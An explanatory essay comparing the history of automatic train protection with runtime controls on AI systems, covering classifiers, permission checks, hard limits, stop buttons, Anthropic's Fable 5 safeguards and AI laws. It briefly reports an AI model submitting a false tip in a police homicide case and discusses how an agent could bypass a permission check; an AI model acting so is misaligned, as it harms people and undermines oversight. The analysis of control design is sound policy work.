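# What the long delay in requiring automatic train protection teaches about requiring runtime controls on AI systems

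## How automatic train protection works

Automatic train protection (ATP) is railway equipment that monitors a train's speed and position and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds safe limits. The driver still controls the train, and on most journeys the equipment never has to brake. The United States ordered its railroads to install an early form of ATP in 1922 and finished its present national system in December 2020. Britain rejected full protection in 1995 because of its cost and still relies mainly on a partial system that was meant to be temporary. This long delay is relevant to lawmakers now considering whether to require high-risk AI systems to run behind a runtime control, a separate component that checks what the system does and can block or stop it. How far the railway experience applies to AI depends a good deal on the engineering.

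### Why a driver needs signals

A train usually cannot stop within the distance its driver can see, because steel wheels grip steel rails weakly. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) gives stopping distances for several trains on a slight downhill slope. A three-coach passenger train at 160 km/h needs 2,107 metres between the first prompt to brake and a standstill, and a high-speed train at 300 km/h needs 7,513 metres. A 600-metre freight train with slow-acting brakes needs 2,189 metres from only 100 km/h. These distances include time for the driver to react and a margin for brakes that perform worse than expected.

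Driving by eye therefore works only at very low speed. The eCFR's *Part 236*, the American federal rules on signals and train control, limits it to 20 miles per hour, or to whatever lower speed lets the driver stop within half the distance visible ahead. To run trains faster, railways divide the line into sections called blocks, put a signal at the entrance to each, and normally allow only one train in a block at a time. A red signal means stop, and a yellow signal before it means start slowing down. The American rules require signals to be far enough apart that a driver who starts braking normally at the yellow can stop by the red.

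Signals give the driver information about the line a kilometre or more beyond what he or she can see, but the safety of everyone on board then depends on one person noticing a coloured light and acting on it promptly. When a train passes a red signal without authority, British railways call it a signal passed at danger, or SPAD. *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), published by RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body, counts 288 SPADs on the main line in 2023/24, 71 of which carried a potentially significant or severe risk.

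### From a warning to full supervision

Engineers have built several devices against the SPAD, and they differ greatly in how much they leave to the driver.

The weakest system is Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS), which dates from the 1950s. Magnets in the track, normally 180 metres before the signal, set off a bell in the cab if the signal is green and a horn if it shows anything else. The driver must press a button to acknowledge the horn. According to the RSSB's *AWS and TPWS Handbook* (2015), the emergency brake comes on if the driver does not do this within two to three seconds. Once the driver presses the button, AWS does nothing more. The horn is also the same for yellow and red, so a driver following another train through a string of yellow signals cancels one horn after another and hears no difference when a signal is red.

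The automatic train stop is older, and somewhat stronger in its better versions. eCFR defines it as a system that applies the brakes automatically and keeps them on until the train has stopped. Here too the driver can often prevent the braking by operating an acknowledging device. With the intermittent type, which acts only at particular points along the track, the rules allow up to 30 seconds for this. If the driver acknowledges a restrictive signal and then ignores it, the brakes may not apply at all, so on that point the intermittent type is no better than AWS. The rules require the continuous type, which picks up a current from the rails along the whole route, to act if the driver fails to acknowledge the signal or fails to obey it. Automatic train control, a closely related system covered by the same rules, also brakes the train whenever it exceeds a preset speed.

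Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) can brake a train whether or not the driver has acknowledged a warning. At selected signals, speed restrictions and buffer stops, loops in the track trigger the brakes if a train arrives too fast or passes the signal at red. RSSB says TPWS is meant to limit the consequences of a signal passed at danger (SPAD). The train may well pass the red signal, but it should stop before it reaches a point where it could hit another train. TPWS covers about 40 per cent of the main-line network, largely at high-risk places such as junction signals, and it does not monitor speed continuously. For that reason, RSSB does not regard it as ATP.

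Full ATP supervises the train along the whole of an equipped line. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the common European form, part of a wider programme called ERTMS. Positive train control (PTC) is the American family of systems that the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 made compulsory on many main lines. The Act lists what a PTC system must prevent and lets the railroads choose the technology.

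The European Railway Agency compares full supervision to a parachute. It describes a device that reacts only when the train passes the red signal as, at best, a parachute that "opens up too close from the ground". The comparison is slightly unfair to TPWS, which can also check a train's speed before the signal, but it correctly separates such devices from full systems, which calculate in advance where braking has to begin.

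### The steps of an intervention

In ETCS, for example, the train first receives a movement authority, a message that states how far it may go. Railway News' *What is ETCS?* describes a simpler version in which the message comes from balises, transponders fixed between the rails. In the more advanced version, a control centre works out the authority based on which sections of track other trains occupy, and sends it by radio. The track equipment also sends the train data on the speed limits and slopes ahead.

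The train then has to establish where it is. Under ETCS, each balise gives a fixed reference point, and the equipment on board measures the distance travelled since the last one. The GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the system on most American freight lines uses satellite positioning, while the one on Amtrak's line between Boston and Washington uses transponders in the track. Because no measurement is exact, the computer in the European examples allows for an error of about 3 per cent in the train's speed and assumes the worst case.

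The computer uses the movement authority, the train's position and its braking data to predict a braking curve, which shows how the train's speed would fall over distance if the brakes came on. Several times a second, the computer calculates the distance the train would need to stop and compares it with the distance the train has left.

As the margin shrinks, the driver gets a series of prompts. About nine seconds before a passenger train would exceed the falling permitted speed, an indication appears on the cab display. If the train does exceed it, the driver gets a more prominent visual warning, then a sound, and has roughly four seconds to brake. Some trains next apply the ordinary service brake automatically, because frequent emergency braking damages both train and track. The computer commands the emergency brake at the last limit, which the European Railway Agency describes as the point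 "beyond which ETCS will bypass the human in charge". In the 160 km/h example, the train covers 578 of the 2,107 metres during the nine seconds and the four seconds, so more than a quarter of the distance exists to let the driver act first.

Lineside signals fix the point where every driver starts to brake, so a train with poor brakes has to run more slowly from the outset. Under ETCS, all trains can run at line speed, and each starts to brake at the point set by its own braking curve. A fixed signal cannot show a different braking point for every train, so full supervision needs a display in the cab.

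### The braking curve in numbers

A simplified braking curve needs only school algebra. Suppose a train has a distance *d* in which to stop. Its brakes slow it at a steady rate *b*, and a delay *t* passes between the command and the moment the brakes take hold. At speed *v* the train covers *vt* during the delay and *v*²/2*b* while braking. It can just stop in time when the two add up to the distance available:

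*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) = *d*

Solving for *v* gives the highest speed the equipment can permit at that distance:

*v* = −*bt* + √(*b*²*t*² + 2*bd*)

If a train brakes at *b* = 0.7 m/s², its brakes need *t* = 5 s to take hold, and it has *d* = 500 m left in which to stop, the permitted speed is about 23 m/s, or 83 km/h. At that speed the train travels 116 metres before the brakes take hold and another 384 metres while they slow it. With 1,000 metres left, the permitted speed would be 123 km/h, and with 100 metres left, only 32 km/h. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the permitted speed falls gently at first and steeply near the stopping point.

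Choosing *b* is the difficult part because brake pads vary, components fail and wet rails reduce grip. ETCS therefore reduces a train's nominal braking rate, multiplying it by one factor for the spread of performance on dry rails and another for the loss on wet ones. In the European Railway Agency's high-speed example, the first factor is around 0.8 and the second is 0.893, so the computer uses somewhat over 70 per cent of the nominal rate. The dry-rail factor depends on the confidence level the infrastructure manager chooses, which in this example allows one emergency braking in a billion to fall short.

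A more pessimistic braking curve makes trains brake earlier. The distance between the first indication and the stopping point strongly affects how closely one train can follow another, so a clearly safe setting may mean fewer trains per hour on a busy line.

Overestimating a train's braking ability is worse than underestimating it. *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, from the British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, warns that ATP cannot supervise speeds and stopping points safely if someone has entered too high a braking figure. If the computer assumes 0.7 m/s² and the train achieves half that, the formula gives a stopping distance of 884 metres from the permitted 83 km/h. The train overruns its 500 metres by 384, even though the computer's arithmetic is correct. The regulator is particularly concerned about freight trains, because their make-up changes from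 trip to trip and the data change with it. Slippery rails can have the same effect even when the data are correct, because the protection system only commands the braking and the wheels still have to grip.

### Failing safe

Signal engineers try to ensure that trains stop when railway equipment fails. In a fail-safe system, a loss of power or of signal has the same effect as an order to halt. American rules call the underlying method the closed circuit principle. A current normally flows through the circuit, and any interruption puts whatever the circuit controls into its most restrictive state.

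The track circuit is the classic example of fail-safe design. A small current runs through the rails of a block and holds a relay in the position that allows a clear signal. When a train enters, its wheels short-circuit the current, the relay drops and the signal goes to red. A dead battery has the same result, and a broken rail normally does too, so the protection works without anyone diagnosing the fault. In AWS, a permanent magnet triggers a warning horn unless an electromagnet, powered only when the signal is green, changes the horn to a bell. If the power fails, every driver gets the warning. If a train under radio-based ETCS stops receiving messages, it can proceed only under the authority it already has and must stop before that runs out.

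Some simpler devices do not fully meet this standard. The federal rules exempt the track equipment of intermittent train stops from the closed circuit principle. TPWS loops carry current only when the signal is red, so a failed loop does not cause a train to brake, and the railway has to detect the fault some other way.

Even when engineers apply fail-safe design fully, it protects only against the faults they foresaw. Signal engineers call a failure that leaves equipment in a dangerous state a wrong-side failure, and the Office of Rail and Road gives the 1988 Clapham Junction collision as its example. ATP would not have prevented that accident, because it enforces the limits the signalling gives it. If the signalling wrongly shows a clear line, ATP lets the train proceed.

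ETCS sets a numerical target for the onboard equipment, which may fail to command the brakes when it should no more than once in a billion hours. The European Railway Agency cautions against confusing this target with the reliability of the brakes themselves. Fail-safe design can also disrupt daily service, because any fault, even a harmless one, can halt a train and those behind it. Railways therefore also give their staff ways to switch the equipment off.

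### What positive train control must do

PTC is a much larger undertaking than a magnet and a horn. Computers on locomotives, units beside the track and servers in dispatching offices exchange data by radio, and GAO counts more than 20 major components that each railroad has to make work together. The 2008 Act requires the whole assembly to prevent four things:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
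- trains entering a work zone without permission
- trains running through a switch (a set of points) left in the wrong position

In all four events, the railway can know the safe limit beforehand and put it into data. Most other railway deaths do not fit that description. Trespassing is the leading cause of rail-related death in the United States, and GAO notes that PTC is not designed to prevent it, or to prevent collisions with road vehicles at level crossings. A person or a car on the track does not appear in the movement authority, and by the time the driver sees either one, the train is often too close to stop. Crossings have one small exception, which is that PTC has to warn the crew or enforce the order when a railroad has issued one because a crossing's warning lights or barriers are faulty.

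Some collisions between trains also remain possible. Where a train may proceed by sight, federal rules count PTC as preventing collisions if it holds the train to the railroad's upper limit of 15 or 20 miles per hour. Below that speed, the driver is responsible for avoiding the train in front.

The first American systems that could stop a train without the driver's help date from the early 1920s, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the regulation that put the Act into effect. The main dates since then in both countries are as follows.

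| Year | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | United States | First federal order to install automatic train stop or train control |
| 1969 | United States | Collision near Darien, Connecticut |
| 1988 | Britain | Collision at Clapham Junction, London |
| 1995 | Britain | Rejection of network-wide ATP |
| 1999 | Britain | Railway Safety Regulations |
| 2008 | United States | Rail Safety Improvement Act |
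| 2015 | United States | Original PTC deadline (31 December) |
| 2018 | United States | Extended PTC deadline (31 December) |
| 2020 | United States | Completion of PTC on the required lines (December) |

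## Runtime controls on AI systems and what the law now requires

An AI model takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. When a company runs the model as an agent, the output can be a request to act, such as to search a database, send a payment or run a program. Ordinary software around the model carries out that request, so the company can put a runtime control there. The control can check what goes into the model and what comes out even if nobody understands the calculation in between, just as ATP works from the train's speed and position without any insight into the driver's thinking.

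### Four kinds of control

Companies mostly rely on four kinds of runtime control, often several at once.

| Control | What goes in | What decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A user's request or the model's answer | A second AI model, trained to recognise certain content | The text passes, or the software blocks it or sends the request elsewhere |
| Permission check | An agent's request to use a tool | Written rules, sometimes with a person's approval | The tool runs, refuses or waits |
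| Hard limit | A quantity, such as a pressure or a sum of money | A fixed figure held outside the model | The action goes no further than the limit |
| Stop function | A command to halt | An authorised person | The system pauses or shuts down |

Classifiers are the least like railway equipment, because they have to judge meaning. ATP compares a speed with a limit, whereas a classifier may have to decide whether a question about a virus comes from a student or from someone planning an attack, using only a few lines that either could have written. Classifiers flag some harmless questions and miss some dangerous ones, and the company chooses which mistake it would rather make.

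A permission check allows or blocks a tool call, the structured request an agent makes to use a tool. If an agent handles refunds for a shop, the rules might let it read any order and issue refunds only against orders the customer has paid for, but never delete a record. The agent's reasons for making a call don't affect the result. The check counts as an interlock, a control that makes a dangerous action impossible until a stated condition holds, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the tool. If the agent also holds the password to the payment system, it can issue refunds without going through the check. Railway signal boxes have used interlocks since the nineteenth century to prevent the signaller from pulling the lever that clears a signal until the points ahead are set correctly.

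Hard limits are the runtime controls most like ATP. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices of up to £500 each and £2,000 a day, and the payment service enforces both limits. However badly the model behaves, the agent can wrongly pay out at most £2,000 a day, and nobody needs to understand the model to know this. If the company runs ten such agents, each with its own allowance, the maximum rises to £20,000 unless the service also caps the total. A fraudulent invoice for £400 could still be paid, so the limits cap the loss but don't prevent it. Relief valves and speed governors do the same job on physical equipment, and may contain no software.

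A stop function depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. Under ETCS, the driver runs the train and the computer steps in if the driver fails to act. With a stop button on an AI system, the computer acts and the person has to step in. That may be good enough for an agent that spends a week on a research task. But an agent that completes a payment in less than a second will finish before anyone can press the button, which can then stop only later payments.

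### Claude Fable 5's safeguards

Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a good example of a product on general sale that uses classifiers. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that criminals could do serious damage with it. In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model of the same class only to a limited group of organisations that defend important software.

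For the general release, Anthropic put classifiers around Fable 5. These smaller, separate AI systems look for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities on a large scale to train a competing one. Fable 5 answers unless they detect one of these subjects, in which case a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers and the user gets a notice. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) gives the same account but says that Opus 4.8 takes over in most cases, which implies that some requests get no answer.

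Handing a request to a weaker model is more like making a train proceed slowly by sight than stopping it. Anthropic says it chose this design because users are far better off with a reply from Opus 4.8 than with a refusal. The design probably helps safety too, because a false alarm disrupts the user less, so the company can set the classifiers to react more often.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a later account of the same system. The company made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Its older classifiers had blocked a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons, but at Fable 5's launch, most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model. Even so, over 95 per cent of early sessions involved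 no handover to that model.

Engineers can calculate the margin in an ETCS braking curve from measured braking performance and a stated target, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a sentence is to being dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry doesn't even have an agreed way to grade how serious an AI safeguard failure is, and it has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

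These classifiers are separate from the model, and Anthropic can remove them without changing it. Claude Mythos 5, which went to vetted cybersecurity organisations on the same day, is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those on cybersecurity. The classifiers are not independent of the company, because Anthropic trains them, sets their margin and decides who may use the model without them. American railway law requires the Federal Railroad Administration to certify a PTC system before a railroad may use it. No agency has that role for a classifier, although researchers from the US Department of Commerce have tested the safeguards.

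On 12 June, after learning of a report about a weakness in the safeguards, the US government took a blunter approach and applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. In the meantime the company trained an additional classifier, which flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. The government could take the product off the market, but it had no published standard that the safeguards had to meet. Anthropic now asks for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models. The company has an interest in that, since equal rules would put its rivals to the same expense.

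### Controls that companies choose and controls that bind them

Anthropic's use of classifiers is mostly voluntary. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it lets them choose how. A developer that adopted a control voluntarily can usually also weaken it, for instance if a competitor offers a model that refuses less.

Contracts can make such choices somewhat more binding. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, part of the terms for its AI services, requires customers to build "strong technical controls on inputs and outputs" into their applications, and these must also cover the applications' decisions and actions. Most legislatures have required less runtime control than this. But customers owe the duty to Microsoft, which can change its terms, and only a law binds all competitors and stays in force when one of them finds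 it inconvenient.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of the new laws. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the top level and places most of its detailed duties on high-risk systems, the level just below. High-risk systems include AI safety components in critical infrastructure and in products such as surgical robots, as well as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. These duties do not apply yet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, gives the postponed dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for safety components inside regulated products.

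An interlock suits only some items on this list. A controller in an electricity network can take a dangerous action at an identifiable moment, and a separate device can block it. Software that sorts job applications causes harm through a pattern across thousands of decisions, each of which may look reasonable on its own, so there is no single dangerous action for an interlock to block.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life. The provider (the body that develops or markets the system) must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics set in advance. It must eliminate or reduce the risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and add control measures "where appropriate" for risks it cannot eliminate. Any remaining risk must be acceptable, and the provider is the first to judge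 whether it is.

Article 12 requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must help people recognise when the system presents a risk and monitor how it operates. Such a log is useful after an accident, as a train's data recorder is, but it does not intervene to prevent one.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The article also requires providers to take account of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This is sensible, because automation bias makes people slow to press the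 button.

One paragraph of Article 14 goes further for AI systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The organisation using the system, called the deployer, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This resembles an interlock because an action must wait for a condition. But the condition is human judgement, the text does not require equipment to enforce it, and the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

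Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and attempts by outsiders to manipulate them. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the article requires neither.

None of the four articles plainly requires an independent automatic interlock, though one can reasonably argue that they sometimes imply one. If an AI system controls the pressure in a gas pipe and a cheap separate limiter would prevent a burst, a provider would struggle to explain how leaving it out reduces the risk as far as is technically feasible. Technical standards written under the Act could explicitly require an interlock, and other product-safety law may already require a guard or an emergency stop on a particular machine. But the argument that the articles imply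 an interlock has to be made case by case, and for most of the listed uses, including electricity supply, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance without an outside body.

The American PTC law lists specific events to prevent, so an inspector can ask whether a system would stop a train before it hits another. The AI Act mostly prescribes a process and a set of qualities, so an inspector can ask whether the provider managed its risks properly, which is harder to answer with a yes or no.

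### American states and South Korea

California's legislature came closer to requiring a way to stop a model when it passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to have a "full shutdown" capability. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly halt the training and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have had to describe the conditions in which it would order a shutdown, and consider whether a sudden one might disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement would not have applied to copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

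This duty would have required the developer to have a way to stop the system, but left the developer to decide when to use it. No separate device would have had to detect danger and act. The clause on infrastructure also raises a problem that railways rarely have. A stationary train is usually safe, but an AI system that balances an electricity network may do more harm by stopping than by carrying on, so somebody has to work out beforehand what a safe halt would be.

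Much of the criticism concerned the bill's scope. It covered only models that both cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, explains why requiring both would have made the bill less effective over time. The state agency could have revised the computing threshold from 2027, but it could not have lowered the dollar threshold as computing got cheaper. The note cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model of that size would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A developer could then have trained an equally powerful model without being subject to the bill's shutdown requirement.

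An early draft also covered models likely to perform as well as those above the computing threshold, which would have closed much of the gap, but legislators removed that clause under industry pressure. Newsom then cited the bill's narrow reach as one reason for his veto, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Other opponents feared that compliance costs would favour large companies and that liability would discourage developers from sharing their models openly.

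The law California did pass, SB 53 of 2025, has been in force since January 2026 and contains no shutdown duty. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. A company whose framework promises classifiers therefore has some legal obligation to use them. But the company writes the framework and may change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

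New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. Even the original prohibition covered only the decision to release a model and would not have required any check on the model's actions afterwards.

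South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European model. Businesses that supply high-impact AI, which includes AI used in energy, drinking water, health care, hiring and lending, must have a risk management plan, arrange for human oversight, and keep records of their safety measures. Developers of models above a computing threshold must identify and reduce risks and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. As in Europe, the law does not require an automatic cut-out, though a regulator might decide that a particular system needs one.

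### Microsoft's two proposals

In the autumn of 2026, Microsoft put forward two ideas based on different views of where control should sit. One is Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the models the company develops itself and was opened to public consultation in September. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft runs to 37 pages and is intended for models developed in 2027 and later (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It places human control above capability and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around a rule.

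A code like this resembles a train driver's rule book. It describes how the model should behave, and Microsoft would then have to train the model to follow it. Rule books have always forbidden drivers to pass red signals, and most drivers obey nearly all the time, but railways added protective equipment for the times when they do not.

In a post on X on 10 October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat every advanced model as a possible insider risk, like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's influence (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He therefore wanted the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model. He compared one of them to an emergency brake that would let someone in authority halt a model at any time, even partway through a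 task.

The emergency brake is one of Nadella's seven principles. He also wants companies to decide for themselves what a model may access, to keep tamper-proof records of its significant actions, and never to let a model check its own work. These are closer to ATP than the brake is. Trains had manual brakes long before ATP, and those brakes work only if someone notices the danger in time. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) discusses Nadella's post alongside a series of recent incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case. A stop button could have prevented that only if someone had been watching at the right moment, whereas a permission check on outgoing messages would have held the tip until someone approved it.

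Nadella's post advises companies and binds no one, including Microsoft. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells other developers' models, including Fable 5, through its cloud service and would gain if customers looked to someone other than the model's maker for control. That does not make the argument wrong. An operator that relies on a provider's assurances has no protection of its own if those assurances are wrong.

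### Restraining a driver and restraining a machine

ATP restrains a human driver, and hardly anyone wants the driver to be free of it at the moment it acts, because the passengers, the railway and the driver would all be harmed if the train ran through a red signal into the path of another. An AI interlock restrains a machine that people often have good reasons to want unrestrained. The skill that would let Fable 5 help an attacker break into a hospital's network would also help the hospital's engineers find the weak point first. That is why Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 at all, whereas no railway gives a trusted group of drivers trains that can pass red signals at full speed.

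The pressure to loosen an AI control comes from ordinary customers as well as wrongdoers. An AI company sells the abilities that its controls restrict, and every false alarm gives a paying user a reason to complain. A cautious braking curve somewhat reduces a railway's capacity, but the railway does not sell journeys above the safe speed. A law on AI interlocks would have to settle who may lift which limit, for what purpose and with whose approval. The PTC law could leave most of those questions aside because nobody has a legitimate reason to cause a collision.

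Article 14, SB 1047 and Nadella all treat a person's authority over the machine as the safeguard, whereas automatic train protection guards against the driver's mistakes. "Human override" can mean the power to halt an AI system, which adds protection, or the power to release it from a limit, which may remove some.

The difference is smaller when an AI system runs physical equipment. A power station's operator has little to gain from pushing a boiler past its safe pressure, whether a person or a model controls it, and engineers can state the limit as a number in advance.

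## How fatal accidents led to legal requirements

Engineers knew how to specify safe limits for a train long before the law required equipment to enforce them across a national network. In the United States and Britain, investigators of fatal collisions repeatedly asked for such equipment, and governments mostly declined to require it. Britain made some protection compulsory in August 1999, and the United States did so in October 2008. The dates only partly support the view that each law was a response to a disaster.

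### A board that could recommend but not order

On 20 August 1969, two Penn Central commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring more than 40. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, was then two years old. In 1970 it asked the Federal Railroad Administration, the regulator, to study whether it could require automatic train control "at points where passenger trains are required to meet other trains", according to *A Brief Overview of Legislation and Regulation Leading to Positive Train Control*, an article based partly on a congressional report.

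The board took another 17 years to ask for a rule. In May 1986, a rear-end collision between a commuter train and a freight train injured 153 people. A year later, in Recommendation R-87-16, the board asked the regulator to make railroads install and operate a system that would keep trains apart automatically. In September 1990, the board put the same item on its first Most Wanted List, a public list of the safety improvements it considers most important, and kept it there until Congress acted in 2008.

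None of this was binding, because the NTSB could only recommend changes. Its *Testimony on Amtrak*, given to a Senate committee in 2019, explains why. Congress created the board in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and moved it out in 1974, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. The department makes safety rules, and an accident may expose a fault in them, so investigators inside the department would be judging their own employer. The board therefore writes no rules and licenses nobody. The department must answer the board's recommendations in writing but may reject them. In 2019, 89 of the board's recommendations to the railway regulator were still open.

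### The voluntary years, 1994 to 2008

The regulator agreed that the equipment would prevent accidents but objected to the price. Reports in 1994, 1999 and 2004 all found that the safety benefits alone were too small to justify the cost of a general requirement.

The Federal Railroad Administration tried instead to help railroads adopt the equipment voluntarily. Its 1994 action plan set up a partnership with the industry, and the agency committed about $40 million to developing and testing prototypes in places from Alaska to Michigan. There was already reason to doubt that successful trials would lead to widespread use. Freight railroads had begun developing computer-based train control in the mid-1980s and tested it with fair success, but never installed it widely, mainly because of the cost.

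On 16 February 1996, a commuter train collided with an Amtrak train near Silver Spring, Maryland. The crash and the fire that followed killed 11 people on the commuter train. The NTSB asked the regulator to require automatic protection on all track used by commuter and intercity passenger trains. The regulator replied in 1998 that the answer was "more affordable technology" and joint action by the railroads. It warned that a costly rule might force passenger railroads to cut services, and that some travellers would then switch to less safe transport. This is a respectable argument, since a rule that moves people from trains to cars could cause more deaths than it prevents, but the reply gave the railroads no deadline to act.

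In 1997 the regulator asked an advisory committee of railroads, unions, suppliers and public agencies to work on positive train control (PTC). The committee's 1999 consensus report defined PTC's three core functions as preventing collisions between trains, enforcing speed restrictions and protecting track workers. In March 2005 a federal rule set a performance standard for computer-based train control, which specified how safe a system had to be and left the design to the railroad. In December 2006 the regulator approved the first version of a system developed for BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, for use on 35 sections of its network.

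By then the United States had an agreed description of PTC, a procedure for approving it and an approved product. The 2008 Act would have been harder to write without them. But the voluntary policy did not get PTC installed across the country. Railroad managers still considered the cost of a national system too high, and the prototypes had done little to reduce it. A joint project in Illinois to develop a single open system did not produce one that worked, although other projects used some of its technology.

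Accidents continued in the meantime. In January 2005, a freight train ran through a switch left in the wrong position at Graniteville, South Carolina, and hit a parked train. Chlorine escaped from a tank car and nine people died. Six months later, two freight trains met head-on at Anding, Mississippi, and four crew members died. The NTSB issued a recommendation after Anding, as it had after Silver Spring.

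### Chatsworth and the 2008 Act

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on. The commuter train's driver had been sending text messages. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) reports that 25 people died and 102 were injured. President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October, 34 days after the crash.

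Congress could require PTC so soon after the Metrolink collision at Chatsworth only because most of the legislation already existed. The Senate had passed its version unanimously on 1 August, six weeks before the crash, according to the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki. *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* (Peterman, 2008), a briefing for members of Congress, lists a PTC deadline among the main provisions of the bill that the House and Senate had each passed in different forms. When the Senate approved the final text by 74 votes to 24 on 1 October, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Passes Rail Safety and Amtrak Bills* described it as very similar to those earlier versions. The short interval still makes the crash look like the cause, and the committee's fact sheet *The Railroad Safety and Positive Train Control Extension Act (S. 650)* begins its explanation of why Congress required PTC with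 the collision.

The Chatsworth crash did affect the timing. The Los Angeles news site LAist, quoting the Daily News, reported that the bill had originally given railroads until 31 December 2018. The Act gave them until the end of 2015. The crash may also have kept the bill from lapsing, since unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress and that Congress had only three months left. Congress had not renewed the federal rail safety programmes for 14 years, so another long wait was quite possible. Railroads finished in December 2020, two years after the bill's original deadline.

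Earlier accidents probably affected the Act's contents more than Chatsworth did. The Act requires PTC to prevent trains from moving through a wrongly set switch, which the 1999 report had not listed among PTC's core functions. The Act also covers busy main lines that carry chemicals poisonous to inhale, even if no passenger trains use them. Graniteville is probably the reason for both requirements.

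The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems (RRR)* (2012) attributes the Act to several "very public accidents" and a series of less publicised ones. It repeats that a general requirement had never passed the normal test, which weighs costs against direct safety benefits. The accidents hadn't changed that result, but Congress had decided that it should no longer determine whether positive train control was required.

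### Clapham Junction and the promise of full protection

British inspectors had also argued for ATP before a disaster brought it to public attention. In August 1986, Major C. F. Rose, the chief inspecting officer of railways, wrote that some form of ATP "will have to come" if Britain was to avoid collisions like a recent one at Wembley.

On the morning of 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in south London, then struck a third. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured. Hidden, a senior barrister appointed by the government, traced the collision to a loose wire left during resignalling work (*Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident*, 1989). The wire fed current into a circuit that should have been dead, so a signal failed to turn red when a train was standing beyond it. Hidden said that only a form of ATP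 independent of the signals could have prevented the accident, and that no such system was feasible.

Hidden nevertheless used the inquiry to press for ATP. British Rail, the state-owned operator, had already committed to a system covering about 80 per cent of passenger miles, and had approved trials on the Great Western main line from London and on the Chiltern line. Hidden's recommendation 46 called for full implementation within five years of choosing a system, with high priority for the busiest lines. British Rail expected to choose in 1991, so on that schedule it would have finished in 1996 or 1997. Recommendation 47 required a progress report to the Railway Inspectorate every six months.

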